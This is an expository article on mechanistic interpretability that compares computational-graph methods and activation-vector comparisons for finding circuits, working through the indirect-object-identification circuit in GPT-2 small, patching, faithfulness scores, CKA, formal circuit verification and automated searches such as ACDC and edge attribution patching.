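# Computational graphs and activation-vector comparisons as ways of finding circuits in neural networks

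## A forward pass seen as a graph and as a series of vectors

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets a network's weights automatically, without labeling what each one does, so researchers have to infer from the weights how the network performs a task. Much of this work is a search for circuits, small portions of the network that together perform it.

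A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output. Researchers searching for circuits describe it in two ways, as a computational graph and as a series of activation vectors. A computational graph divides the network into parts, with an arrow, or edge, wherever one part uses another's output. An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer or a single part produces at one position in an input text. Researchers subtract these vectors from one another, or measure how similar they are, to work out where in the network a task is performed.

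### One prompt through GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the most widely used task in circuit discovery. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". One simple way to solve the task is to choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

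Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that uses the transformer design, as today's large language models do. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block (a small network inside the model). The forward pass begins by splitting the prompt into tokens, which here are mostly whole words. The model looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector for the token's position in the sentence. The sum is the starting vector for that position. Each head and MLP block then adds its output to the vector at every position, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

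An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query from the stream at the receiving position, and a key from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. People say a head "attends" to a word when it gives that word's position a large weight. The head also computes a third vector, the value, at each of these positions. It averages the values by weight, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the receiving position's stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger hidden layer of neurons, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and shrinks the result back to the size of the stream.

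After the twelfth layer, the model rescales the vector at the last position, "to", and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. On Wang and colleagues' prompts, "Mary" outscores "John" 99.3% of the time. The mean gap between the two logits is 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, but the right name gets a probability of only 49% on average because other tokens also get some of the probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, so a success rate on IOI means little unless you know the prompts and the scoring rule.

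Wang and colleagues also worked out roughly what happens between the input and the output. At the second "John", a few heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal recording that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. At "to", later heads attend to the second "John" and copy that signal into the stream at "to". The last group, the Name Mover Heads, compute their queries from that stream, so the signal steers their attention away from both Johns and towards "Mary", which gets an attention weight of 0.59 on average. They then copy the name they attend to into the output.

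### From the running sum to a graph

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed treating the residual stream as a channel that does no processing of its own and through which all the layers communicate. The graph follows from taking the word "sum" literally. Suppose a toy transformer has two layers, with heads a₁ and a₂ and MLP block m₁ in the first, and b₁, b₂ and m₂ in the second. If e is the starting vector, the final stream is

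e + a₁ + a₂ + m₁ + b₁ + b₂ + m₂

and the input to head b₁ is e + a₁ + a₂ + m₁. Chen and colleagues give the rule for drawing edges: where a part computes f(a + b), draw one edge from a to f and another from b to f. So b₁ has four incoming edges, one of them straight from the starting vector. It has none from b₂, because the heads of a layer run side by side. Block m₂ comes after both heads and has six, and the output has seven. The edges reach back to every earlier component, and not only to the layer just before. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the software does not compute these long edges separately. It keeps a single total, and the additivity of the stream is what justifies splitting that total up again.

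In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This total exactly matches a graph in which each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, with 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. With a single input per head, the same network would have 11,611 edges.

An edge in this full graph means only that one component could read another's output; the weights determine whether it does. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix one layer uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it. The product, which they call "virtual weights", measures how much the later layer picks up of what the earlier one wrote. A head typically works in 64 or 128 of the stream's hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream and never interact.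 The full graph is also the same for every task, so researchers can learn about IOI from it only after removing most of its edges.

The final stream is a sum of component outputs, but a commenter on the forum post *The Residual Expansion* objects to splitting it further into a sum over all the separate paths from input to output. Heads and MLP blocks are non-linear, so the output for a + b is in general not the output for a plus the output for b. The objection doesn't affect the graph's edges, but it means that the paths don't make independent contributions. Elhage and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, leave out layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each component takes the stream as input, to keep the equations simple.

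### Choosing the nodes

Researchers choose how finely to divide a transformer into nodes. The usual nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Conmy and colleagues list finer divisions, with separate nodes for a head's query, key and value, for individual neurons, or for each token position. Wang and colleagues used heads at particular positions as nodes and did not intervene on the MLP blocks. Their IOI circuit has 26 heads, which they give as 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. That percentage cannot be compared with a percentage of edges in the graph that Hanna and colleagues use, though both describe "the circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small".

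The choice of nodes also limits what a circuit can reveal. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use edges between whole components, and they note that their results leave open whether the network specialises by token position or inside a component. With finer nodes, the size of a circuit can depend on which values are used as nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many nodes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, counting one neuron at two positions as two nodes. Circuits made of neurons in the MLP's hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the individual numbers in the MLP's output. They argue that the non-linear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes each one more likely to represent something meaningful, whereas the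 coordinates of the output are arbitrary axes.

Nodes can also come from outside the original network. *Circuit Tracing* uses an auxiliary model to approximate the MLP blocks with units that are easier to interpret, then graphs those units for a single prompt. Unlike the graph of components, this graph changes with the input.

### Testing a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims is responsible for a task. The simplest way to test this claim is ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with something uninformative and seeing what changes. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on a head's usual output level. They instead used average activations over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Averaging a head's output over many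 of these sentences removes the information about which name it carries but keeps the information that it carries a name.

Activation patching is more specific, because the replacement comes from one chosen input. Makou and colleagues describe three passes. The first runs the original prompt, the second runs an altered prompt, and the third reruns one of them with a component's activation taken from the other run, while everything after that component proceeds as usual. Wang and colleagues took the heads that pass on the "repeated name" signal and replaced their outputs with those from sentences in which the first two names were swapped ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). This kept John as the subject and changed only the position of his first mention. The logit gap went from 3.55 in favour of "Mary" to 0.99 in favour of "John", so those heads must carry the position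 where the name first occurred as well as the name itself. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, restoring an original activation in the altered run to see whether the right answer comes back.

Faithfulness applies the same idea to a whole circuit. Leave the circuit alone, ablate or patch everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node v as a sum over its incoming edges,

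Σ [ i·z + (1 − i)·z′ ]

where z is the sending node's output in the current run, z′ its output on the altered prompt, and i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. With every i at 1 this is the ordinary model, and with every i at 0 it is the model on the altered prompt.

Researchers calculate faithfulness scores in several ways. Wang and colleagues' circuit falls 0.46 short of the full model's gap of 3.56, so they report 87%. Arora and colleagues first subtract from both scores whatever remains when every node is ablated. If that remainder were 0.5, the same circuit would score 85%. Makou and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy between studies that keep only the selected edges and studies that keep all of a component's outgoing edges once any one of them is in the circuit. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

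### One vector per layer

The other description, as a series of vectors, leaves out the edges. Recording the residual stream at "to" before the first layer and after each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers gives thirteen vectors. A layer's vectors at all positions form a slice through the graph. They contain the total at that depth but don't show which component added what.

Researchers usually interpret such a vector by looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "the subject is plural." They commonly assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, separates this assumption into three claims: that a feature's value is a single number, that projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction approximately recovers this number, and that the whole vector is a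 sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Bushnaq doubts the third claim. He thinks the features a model uses need not add up to its activations.

Even if all three claims hold, there may be more features than dimensions. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles. If three features are placed there, 120 degrees apart, a reading of one also picks up minus half the value of each of the others. This interference is tolerable if the features seldom occur together. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes a network harder to study because a single neuron then responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition in the residual stream because of the stream's limited capacity. An MLP block commonly has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through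 a 50-layer model, the stream connects 25 earlier blocks to 25 later ones, and each group has 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Comparing the vectors

"Comparing activations" can mean three different experiments, and much confusion comes from running them together.

If a researcher runs the IOI prompt through a network once with "John gave" and once with "Sally gave", the difference between the two activation vectors is a contrast vector. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) uses two such differences. One comes from the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and the other from running the answers "Paris" and "Rome" through the model on their own. A component scores highly if its output changes between the prompts in the same direction as the difference between the answers. A contrast vector shows that a component responds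 to what changed in the input, but not whether anything later in the network uses that response. The subtraction also appears in graph methods. The edge scores that Hanna and colleagues study multiply z′ − z by a gradient, which estimates how strongly the output depends on that edge.

A measure of representational similarity compares two layers, or two networks, by how they arrange the same inputs. Subtracting vectors doesn't work between networks, because the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions and their axes need not correspond. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, without changing the model's behaviour. For example, one can feed both networks the same hundred sentences, record how far apart each pair of sentences lies in each network, and check whether the two sets of distances agree. High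 agreement means that the networks group the sentences similarly, but they could do so by different computations.

The remaining experiment compares one network before and after an intervention. Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads and expected the network to fail at the task, but the logit gap fell by only 5%. They then remeasured how far each head's output pushed towards "Mary" or "John". Heads that had previously contributed little now produced most of the gap, and a head that had pushed against the right name now pushed for it. The comparison located these backup heads, but the causal evidence came from the intervention and could not have come from measurements on the intact network.

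Researchers disagree about how much vectors can explain without that help. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, argues that representations alone cannot explain how a model does something, and that an explanation must also describe the computations built on them. Saurez and colleagues maintain that the geometry of the vectors is enough to recover circuits comparable to those from gradient-based methods. Settling this requires evidence about what each description shows about a circuit, how much computing and labour it takes, and which of the resulting features a person can interpret.

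## Formal arguments about what a graph or a layer's vector can determine

Part of the disagreement over what vectors can explain is mathematical, and we can settle some of it by working through small networks by hand. A layer's vector consists of values taken from the network's computational graph.

### A layer as a cut through the graph

A set of nodes in a computational graph is a complete cut if every path from the input to the output passes through at least one of them. If some path avoids all of them, the cut is incomplete, as is usually the case for a single neuron. Pausing the software halfway through a forward pass gives an example of a complete cut. To resume, the software needs only the values of finished nodes that are inputs to unfinished ones, and those finished nodes form a complete cut. It can discard all the other values.

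Everything after a complete cut depends on the input only through the values at the cut. Two inputs that produce the same values there also produce the same output. Anyone who has those values and the later weights can compute the output without seeing the input. Neither is guaranteed if the cut is incomplete.

In a transformer, the residual stream after layer six is a complete cut if it includes every position. The outputs of layer six's heads and MLP block are not a complete cut, because the long edges from earlier components bypass them. The stream at a single position is also usually incomplete. For example, on the IOI prompt, an early-layer vector at "to" may contain nothing about the repeated name, because later heads have not yet copied that information from the second "John". Researchers who compare vectors only at the last position therefore have an incomplete cut until the last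 attention heads have written their outputs.

A layer seems the natural place to cut a network of fully connected layers. Each neuron depends on every neuron in the layer before it, so the software must hold one entire layer at some point, whatever order it works in, and few other complete cuts exist. But some connections may do nothing, such as those with a weight of zero, and removing them makes new cuts possible. Suppose neurons a and b are in the first layer, c and d are in the second, and pruning leaves only the connections from a to c and from b to d. Then a and d together form a complete cut that spans two layers. Because c and d are non-linear functions of a and b respectively, the sum a + d is not a direction in either layer's vector. If the network represented a feature as this sum, someone searching layer by layer for directions would miss it.

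Whether trained networks have features in multi-layer cuts is an open question. One test would be to search for inputs that maximise activation along a direction in such a cut, and see whether a person can recognise what those inputs have in common. If this worked only for single layers, something about the graph ought to explain why. Choosing which cuts and directions to try looks very hard.

### Two networks with identical vectors

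A complete cut fixes the output, but it does not fix the circuit that produced the values at the cut. Take a stream of two numbers, (h₁, h₂), that starts at (0, 0), and let the output be h₁. Components A and B each read the inputs x₁ and x₂ directly and add something to the stream. Networks P and Q differ only in what the components write:

| Network | A writes | B writes | Stream after both | Output |
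|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (2x₁, x₂) | 2x₁ |
| Q | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, 0) | (2x₁, x₂) | 2x₁ |

The final streams are identical for every input, so no method of comparing them can distinguish P from Q, but ablation can. At x₁ = 1, both networks output 2. Replacing A's output with zeros makes P output 0 and Q output 1, because B still supplies half of the original total in Q. The circuit is A alone in P, and A and B together in Q.

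The information disappears when the software adds the two outputs. Before the addition, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, A's output is (2, 0) in P and (1, 0) in Q, so a researcher who records it there can easily tell the networks apart. That is still a comparison of vectors, but it depends on the graph to show where to record them.

The size of a change in the vector is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. Raising x₂ from 0 to 3 moves the stream by a distance of 3 but doesn't change the output, which never depends on x₂. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 moves the stream by only 2, and the output rises by 2. A contrast vector for x₂ would therefore be longer than one for x₁.

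The graph also cannot separate signals that share an edge. In P, ablation confirms that the edge from A to the output matters, but A writes two signals to the stream, and that edge covers both. Someone who noticed how strongly A responds to x₂ could easily conclude that A's function is to pass x₂ to the output. Making each signal a separate node and patching them one at a time avoids this mistake. The signals are easy to split here because they lie along the two axes. In a real residual stream, nobody knows the directions in advance, and finding them is a task for vector methods.

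### What similarity scores ignore

The usual score for two activation vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the dot product and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The score doesn't depend on the length of either vector, and it stays the same if both vectors are rotated in the same way. In network P, the stream is (2, 0) when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Doubling x₁ gives (4, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original even though the output has doubled. Setting x₂ to 3 instead gives (2, 3), which has a similarity of 0.55 with the original even though the output hasn't changed.

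Cosine similarity makes no sense between networks whose axes don't correspond. For that purpose Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). Run the same n inputs through both networks, put one network's activation vectors in the rows of a table X and the other's in a table Y, and subtract its mean from every column. Then

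CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a table. An equivalent description may be easier to picture. The table XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs as the first network represents them, and YYᵀ holds the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, read as long lists of numbers, and it runs from 0 to 1.

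Rotating, reflecting or reordering the axes of either network alone doesn't change CKA, nor does multiplying all of one network's activations by a constant, but stretching along one axis does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to have this sensitivity because some indices, such as the older canonical correlation analysis, are unchanged by every invertible linear transformation. With a hundred inputs and 768 neurons, some invertible transformation will turn almost any arrangement of the hundred points into almost any other, so such an index can't distinguish them. They proved that this happens whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights agree on which directions have large activations, so ignoring scale discards real information.

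None of this ties the CKA score to the function a network computes. A network R whose stream is (x₁, x₂) and whose output is 2h₁ computes the same function as network P. But over the four inputs in which x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, its CKA with P is 0.86, because R's first axis is half as long as P's. A network T with the same stream as P but with h₂ as its output computes a different function, and its CKA with P is 1.

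Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, showed the same gap in trained image classifiers. They judged functional similarity by stitching, in which one network's activations at some layer pass through a linear map plus a constant and then into the next part of another network. If the combined network still classifies images well, the second network can use the first one's representation. Separately trained networks of the same design could usually use each other's representations, and even the worst combinations in one popular design kept 80% of the original accuracy.

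They then stitched a network to itself, starting with the identity map and training it to lower the CKA score while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 and accuracy barely changed. For comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 when they mapped activations between networks of similar design. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two layers can't do the same job. The experiment doesn't show that CKA misleads this badly in ordinary use, because they trained the map specifically to lower the score.

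### When function fixes representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that a network's function and the distances between its hidden vectors can each change without the other in networks with two linear layers, where the mathematics is tractable. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden vector W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the output unchanged because M⁻¹ and M cancel. The hidden vectors become MW₁x, and the distances between them generally change unless M only rotates or reflects them. Conversely, changing W₂ alone gives a different function with the same hidden vectors.

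Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. Many of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the hidden vectors. In one demonstration, the network had to place items in a hierarchy of categories. The researchers found weights that solved the task perfectly while arranging the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant.

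They found that good performance on new data does not rule out such solutions, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, since the effect of that noise depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the weights can rule them out. For example, a one-neuron network with w₁ = w₂ = 1 computes the same function as one with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. If independent noise of variance σ² is added to each weight, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is (w₁² + w₂²)σ² + σ⁴, so the main term is 2σ² for the first network and about 100σ² for the second. In larger networks the expected error from weight noise has a similar form, growing with the size of the hidden vectors and the output weights. Minimising it fixes the hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection, so the table of similarities between inputs depends only on the training data.

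So robustness to weight noise restores the link between a network's function and its table of similarities, but mainly in one direction, because networks with the same table can still compute different functions. The formula implies that swapping the labels of two output categories throughout the training data changes the most robust network's answers but leaves its table the same.

The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks. To test a non-linear case, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activations on 1,024 training images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set. They also built enlarged versions of trained networks that computed exactly the same function, for instance by adding neurons that did not affect the output.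 Most of the enlarged networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights were noisy, as the linear theory suggests.

Ordinary training may well favour the more robust solutions, because gradient descent often leads to small weights. This would fit Kornblith and colleagues' finding that separately trained networks resemble each other. But this is only a tendency, and anyone who infers a shared function from a high similarity score relies on it.

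### Information that is present and information in use

In network P, x₂ is directly readable from the stream, but the output never depends on it. Researchers usually detect such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from activation vectors. An accurate probe shows that the property is decodable. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers must separately establish whether the network uses it. They cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task didn't require, and others in which a probe's accuracy didn't reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour depended on the property. Researchers usually test whether a network uses information by ablating or patching it.

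Even a successful intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, as with the edge from A to the output. Interventions also cause changes in other parts of the system. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues compare this with transformers in which later components partly compensate for an ablated head, as the backup heads did in the IOI experiments.

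They advise stating the operation a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions that a rival account would not share. In network P, if A passes x₁ to the output, then patching in A's activation from an input with a different x₁ should change the output, and patching from an input with a different x₂ should not. If A passes x₂ instead, the reverse should happen.

### Finding a known circuit in another network

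In the forum post *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, John Wentworth complains that researchers have to redo much of their work whenever a new network comes out. It would help if they could search other networks for a circuit they already understand.

Finding a known circuit in a new network is, as a pure graph problem, a search for a subgraph of that network with the same structure as the circuit. The general version of this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graphs. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small, not counting the ways to assign roles to those heads.

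Comparing activations seems to take far less computation. One runs the same inputs through both networks, records how strongly each node responds to each input, and pairs every node in the known circuit with the node in the new network whose responses are most similar. For 26 heads and 144 candidates, that takes 3,744 comparisons. One can then repeat the check on the nodes that feed into each match. For image networks, researchers have built families of synthetic pictures for this kind of purpose. In one such family, the angle of a boundary between fine and coarse texture changes gradually, and particular neurons respond smoothly to the change. It is much less obvious how to vary a sentence that smoothly. Also, if many nodes respond alike, the number of combinations to check starts to grow again.

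Wentworth objects that single nodes may be the wrong thing to match. A network can store the relevant information in a direction across many neurons, or in a simple change to a weight matrix. If the stream (x₁, x₂) is rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate becomes a mixture of x₁ and x₂. Over the four inputs used earlier, the best match for x₁ among the new coordinates has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although the rotated stream contains the same information. CKA between the two streams would still be 1, but it compares whole layers and wouldn't show which direction now represents x₁. Heads and MLP blocks are less prone to this problem because the network's design fixes their boundaries, but the neurons and directions inside them may not match.

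The example of P and Q also shows that even if two nodes respond identically to every input, they may have different effects on later computation. Matching responses can produce a short list of candidates with little compute, but researchers then have to check them by intervening in the new network.

### Proving that a circuit agrees with the full network

Interventions have a limit too, since researchers normally measure faithfulness on a finite set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region. For an example input x, the requirement is

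‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of x

where f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values, and δ is the permitted error. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output over a whole region. The search begins with the full network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the guarantee still holds.

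They compared this with an otherwise identical search that checked the error only on sampled inputs. The nodes were neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST). In the networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet), the nodes were convolutional filters, which detect patterns in images.

| Dataset | Mean size, sampled search | Robust circuits, sampled search | Mean size, proved search | Mean time, proved search |
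|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Every circuit from the proved search met the requirement, but these circuits had a few extra nodes and took a long time to find. The sampled search took less than a second. Most circuits that passed on the sampled inputs failed on some nearby input, as the low percentages in the third column show.

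Holding the rest of the network at fixed values is an arbitrary choice, so Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against every set of values that the excluded parts could take for inputs in a region. Circuits they found by setting those parts to their average values passed this test 33.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 63.3% on TaxiNet. The certified circuits were about the same size as these.

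A circuit proven to agree with the full network may not be unique, or even small. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six nodes that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six with ⊕ gives x₂. The first three nodes also give x₂, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so it looks minimal. But removing the second and third together leaves the first, which gives x₂ by itself. The second and fourth nodes form another faithful circuit, x₁⊕(x₁⊕x₂), and neither works alone. This circuit shares no node with the one made of only the first node, yet both match the full network on every possible input, so agreement gives no basis for choosing between them. Repeated searches in language models run into the same ambiguity.

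The example also shows why removing parts one at a time can stop too early. The first node alone is a faithful circuit, but adding the second makes it unfaithful. If adding parts never broke a faithful circuit, the one-at-a-time search would always end with a circuit from which no set of nodes could be removed without breaking it. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts never breaks faithfulness when their guarantees for inputs and for excluded parts are combined, provided that the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region. This condition is demanding because later activations depend on earlier ones. Even when it holds, the search may miss the smallest circuit.

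Scale is the main practical obstacle. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this approach and attempts to prove a model's accuracy from an account of its mechanism are still limited to small models. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only after giving the model simpler attention and activation functions, removing its normalisation steps after training, and replacing attention heads with short symbolic programs. The resulting circuit has three edges and chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. It chose correctly on all of a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, and small changes to the final residual stream provably did not alter its choice. For the closely related task of closing brackets, no circuit smaller than all 144 heads matched exactly. Somani states that the proof applies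 to the modified model and to those prompts.

A different kind of guarantee does reach the ordinary GPT-2 small. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that a circuit would stay the same if someone made a few changes to the set of examples used to find it. They delete each example at random with probability p, run an existing search method on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component is in the circuit if the search includes it in more than a fraction τ of all such random runs, and out if the search excludes it that often; otherwise they leave it undecided. The decision then holds for any

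r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions, up to a small chance of error from estimating the fraction with a limited number of runs. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. On language tasks including IOI, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than those from the underlying search, with equal or better accuracy. The method scales because it treats the search as a black box and proves nothing about the network's computation. If the search made the same mistake on nearly every subset of the examples, the mistake would receive a certificate too.

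## Intervention experiments that search the graph

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, working back from the output towards the input with one patching experiment after another. Later researchers automated parts of this search. Others patched a layer's vector, or part of it, instead of individual components.

### The IOI circuit, traced by hand

Patching a head's output can affect the logits by any route, including through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find what each head affects directly. They choose a head and a receiver, such as the logits or another head's query. They run the original prompt, but give the receiver the chosen head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names. The change can reach the receiver through the residual stream and the MLP blocks, but not through other attention heads. Everything after the receiver runs as usual,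 and the fall in the logit gap between "Mary" and "John" shows how much that route matters.

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them are the Name Mover Heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to make confident mistakes less likely.

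Taking the Name Mover Heads' queries as the next receiver led to four S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8. The values of those four led to heads that act at the second "John", and the keys of some of these led back to the Previous Token Heads. The whole circuit has seven classes of heads:

| Class | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | "went" | first "John" | copies information about "John" to the next word |
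| Duplicate Token | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repeat and its position |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | signals the repeat and its position |
| S-Inhibition | "to" | second "John" | turns the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover | "to" | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the name's score |
| Backup Name Mover | "to" | varies | copies the name if the Name Mover Heads fail |

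Induction Heads were already known to continue repeated sequences by raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". In this circuit, they mostly supply a name's position. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads to change the apparent position of the first "John". This reduced the logit gap by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

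If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%.

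They also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning it included everything the model uses for the task. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class, produced only small differences. But a greedy search found sets of heads that, when removed, made the circuit's logit gap differ from the model's by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap. Those sets mixed heads from several classes and were not easy to interpret.

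Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this problem. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. Yet it was easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because removals that broke the smaller circuit often left the full model working.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues observed that several such studies follow the same routine. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score, divide the network into nodes, and patch repeatedly to discard the parts that don't matter to the behaviour. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates the patching.

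ACDC starts with the full graph and visits the nodes in order from output to input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces the signal on an edge with its value from an altered prompt, and runs the model. It removes the edge permanently if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is the part of the graph that remains, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far H's predicted probabilities are from G's. Raising τ usually gives a smaller circuit.

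One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in a circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

However, ACDC is sensitive to its settings. On IOI it did worse when it used the logit gap instead of KL divergence, and in another experiment the order in which it tested edges changed the result. The choice of ablation also mattered. On two small networks compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from altered inputs, but found the correct circuit at every threshold when it replaced them with zeros. Wang and colleagues had gotten noisy results with zeros on IOI, so it seems no single ablation is right for every network.

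ACDC also returns a list of edges with no explanation of what the components do. A researcher still has to find out that a head copies names, for example by studying its attention and designing a test like the one for the Name Mover Heads. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that researchers have increasingly automated the search, but explaining the resulting circuit still largely requires human analysis.

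### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge, which is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Hanna and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda, estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes record every component's output on the original and altered prompts. The backward pass computes gradients, which show how fast a loss, such as the negative of the logit gap, would change if each component's input changed slightly. The score for an edge from u to v is

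(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and altered prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the original prompt. The difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ is a contrast vector, and the gradient turns it into an estimate of the effect on the loss. Researchers then build a circuit from high-scoring edges.

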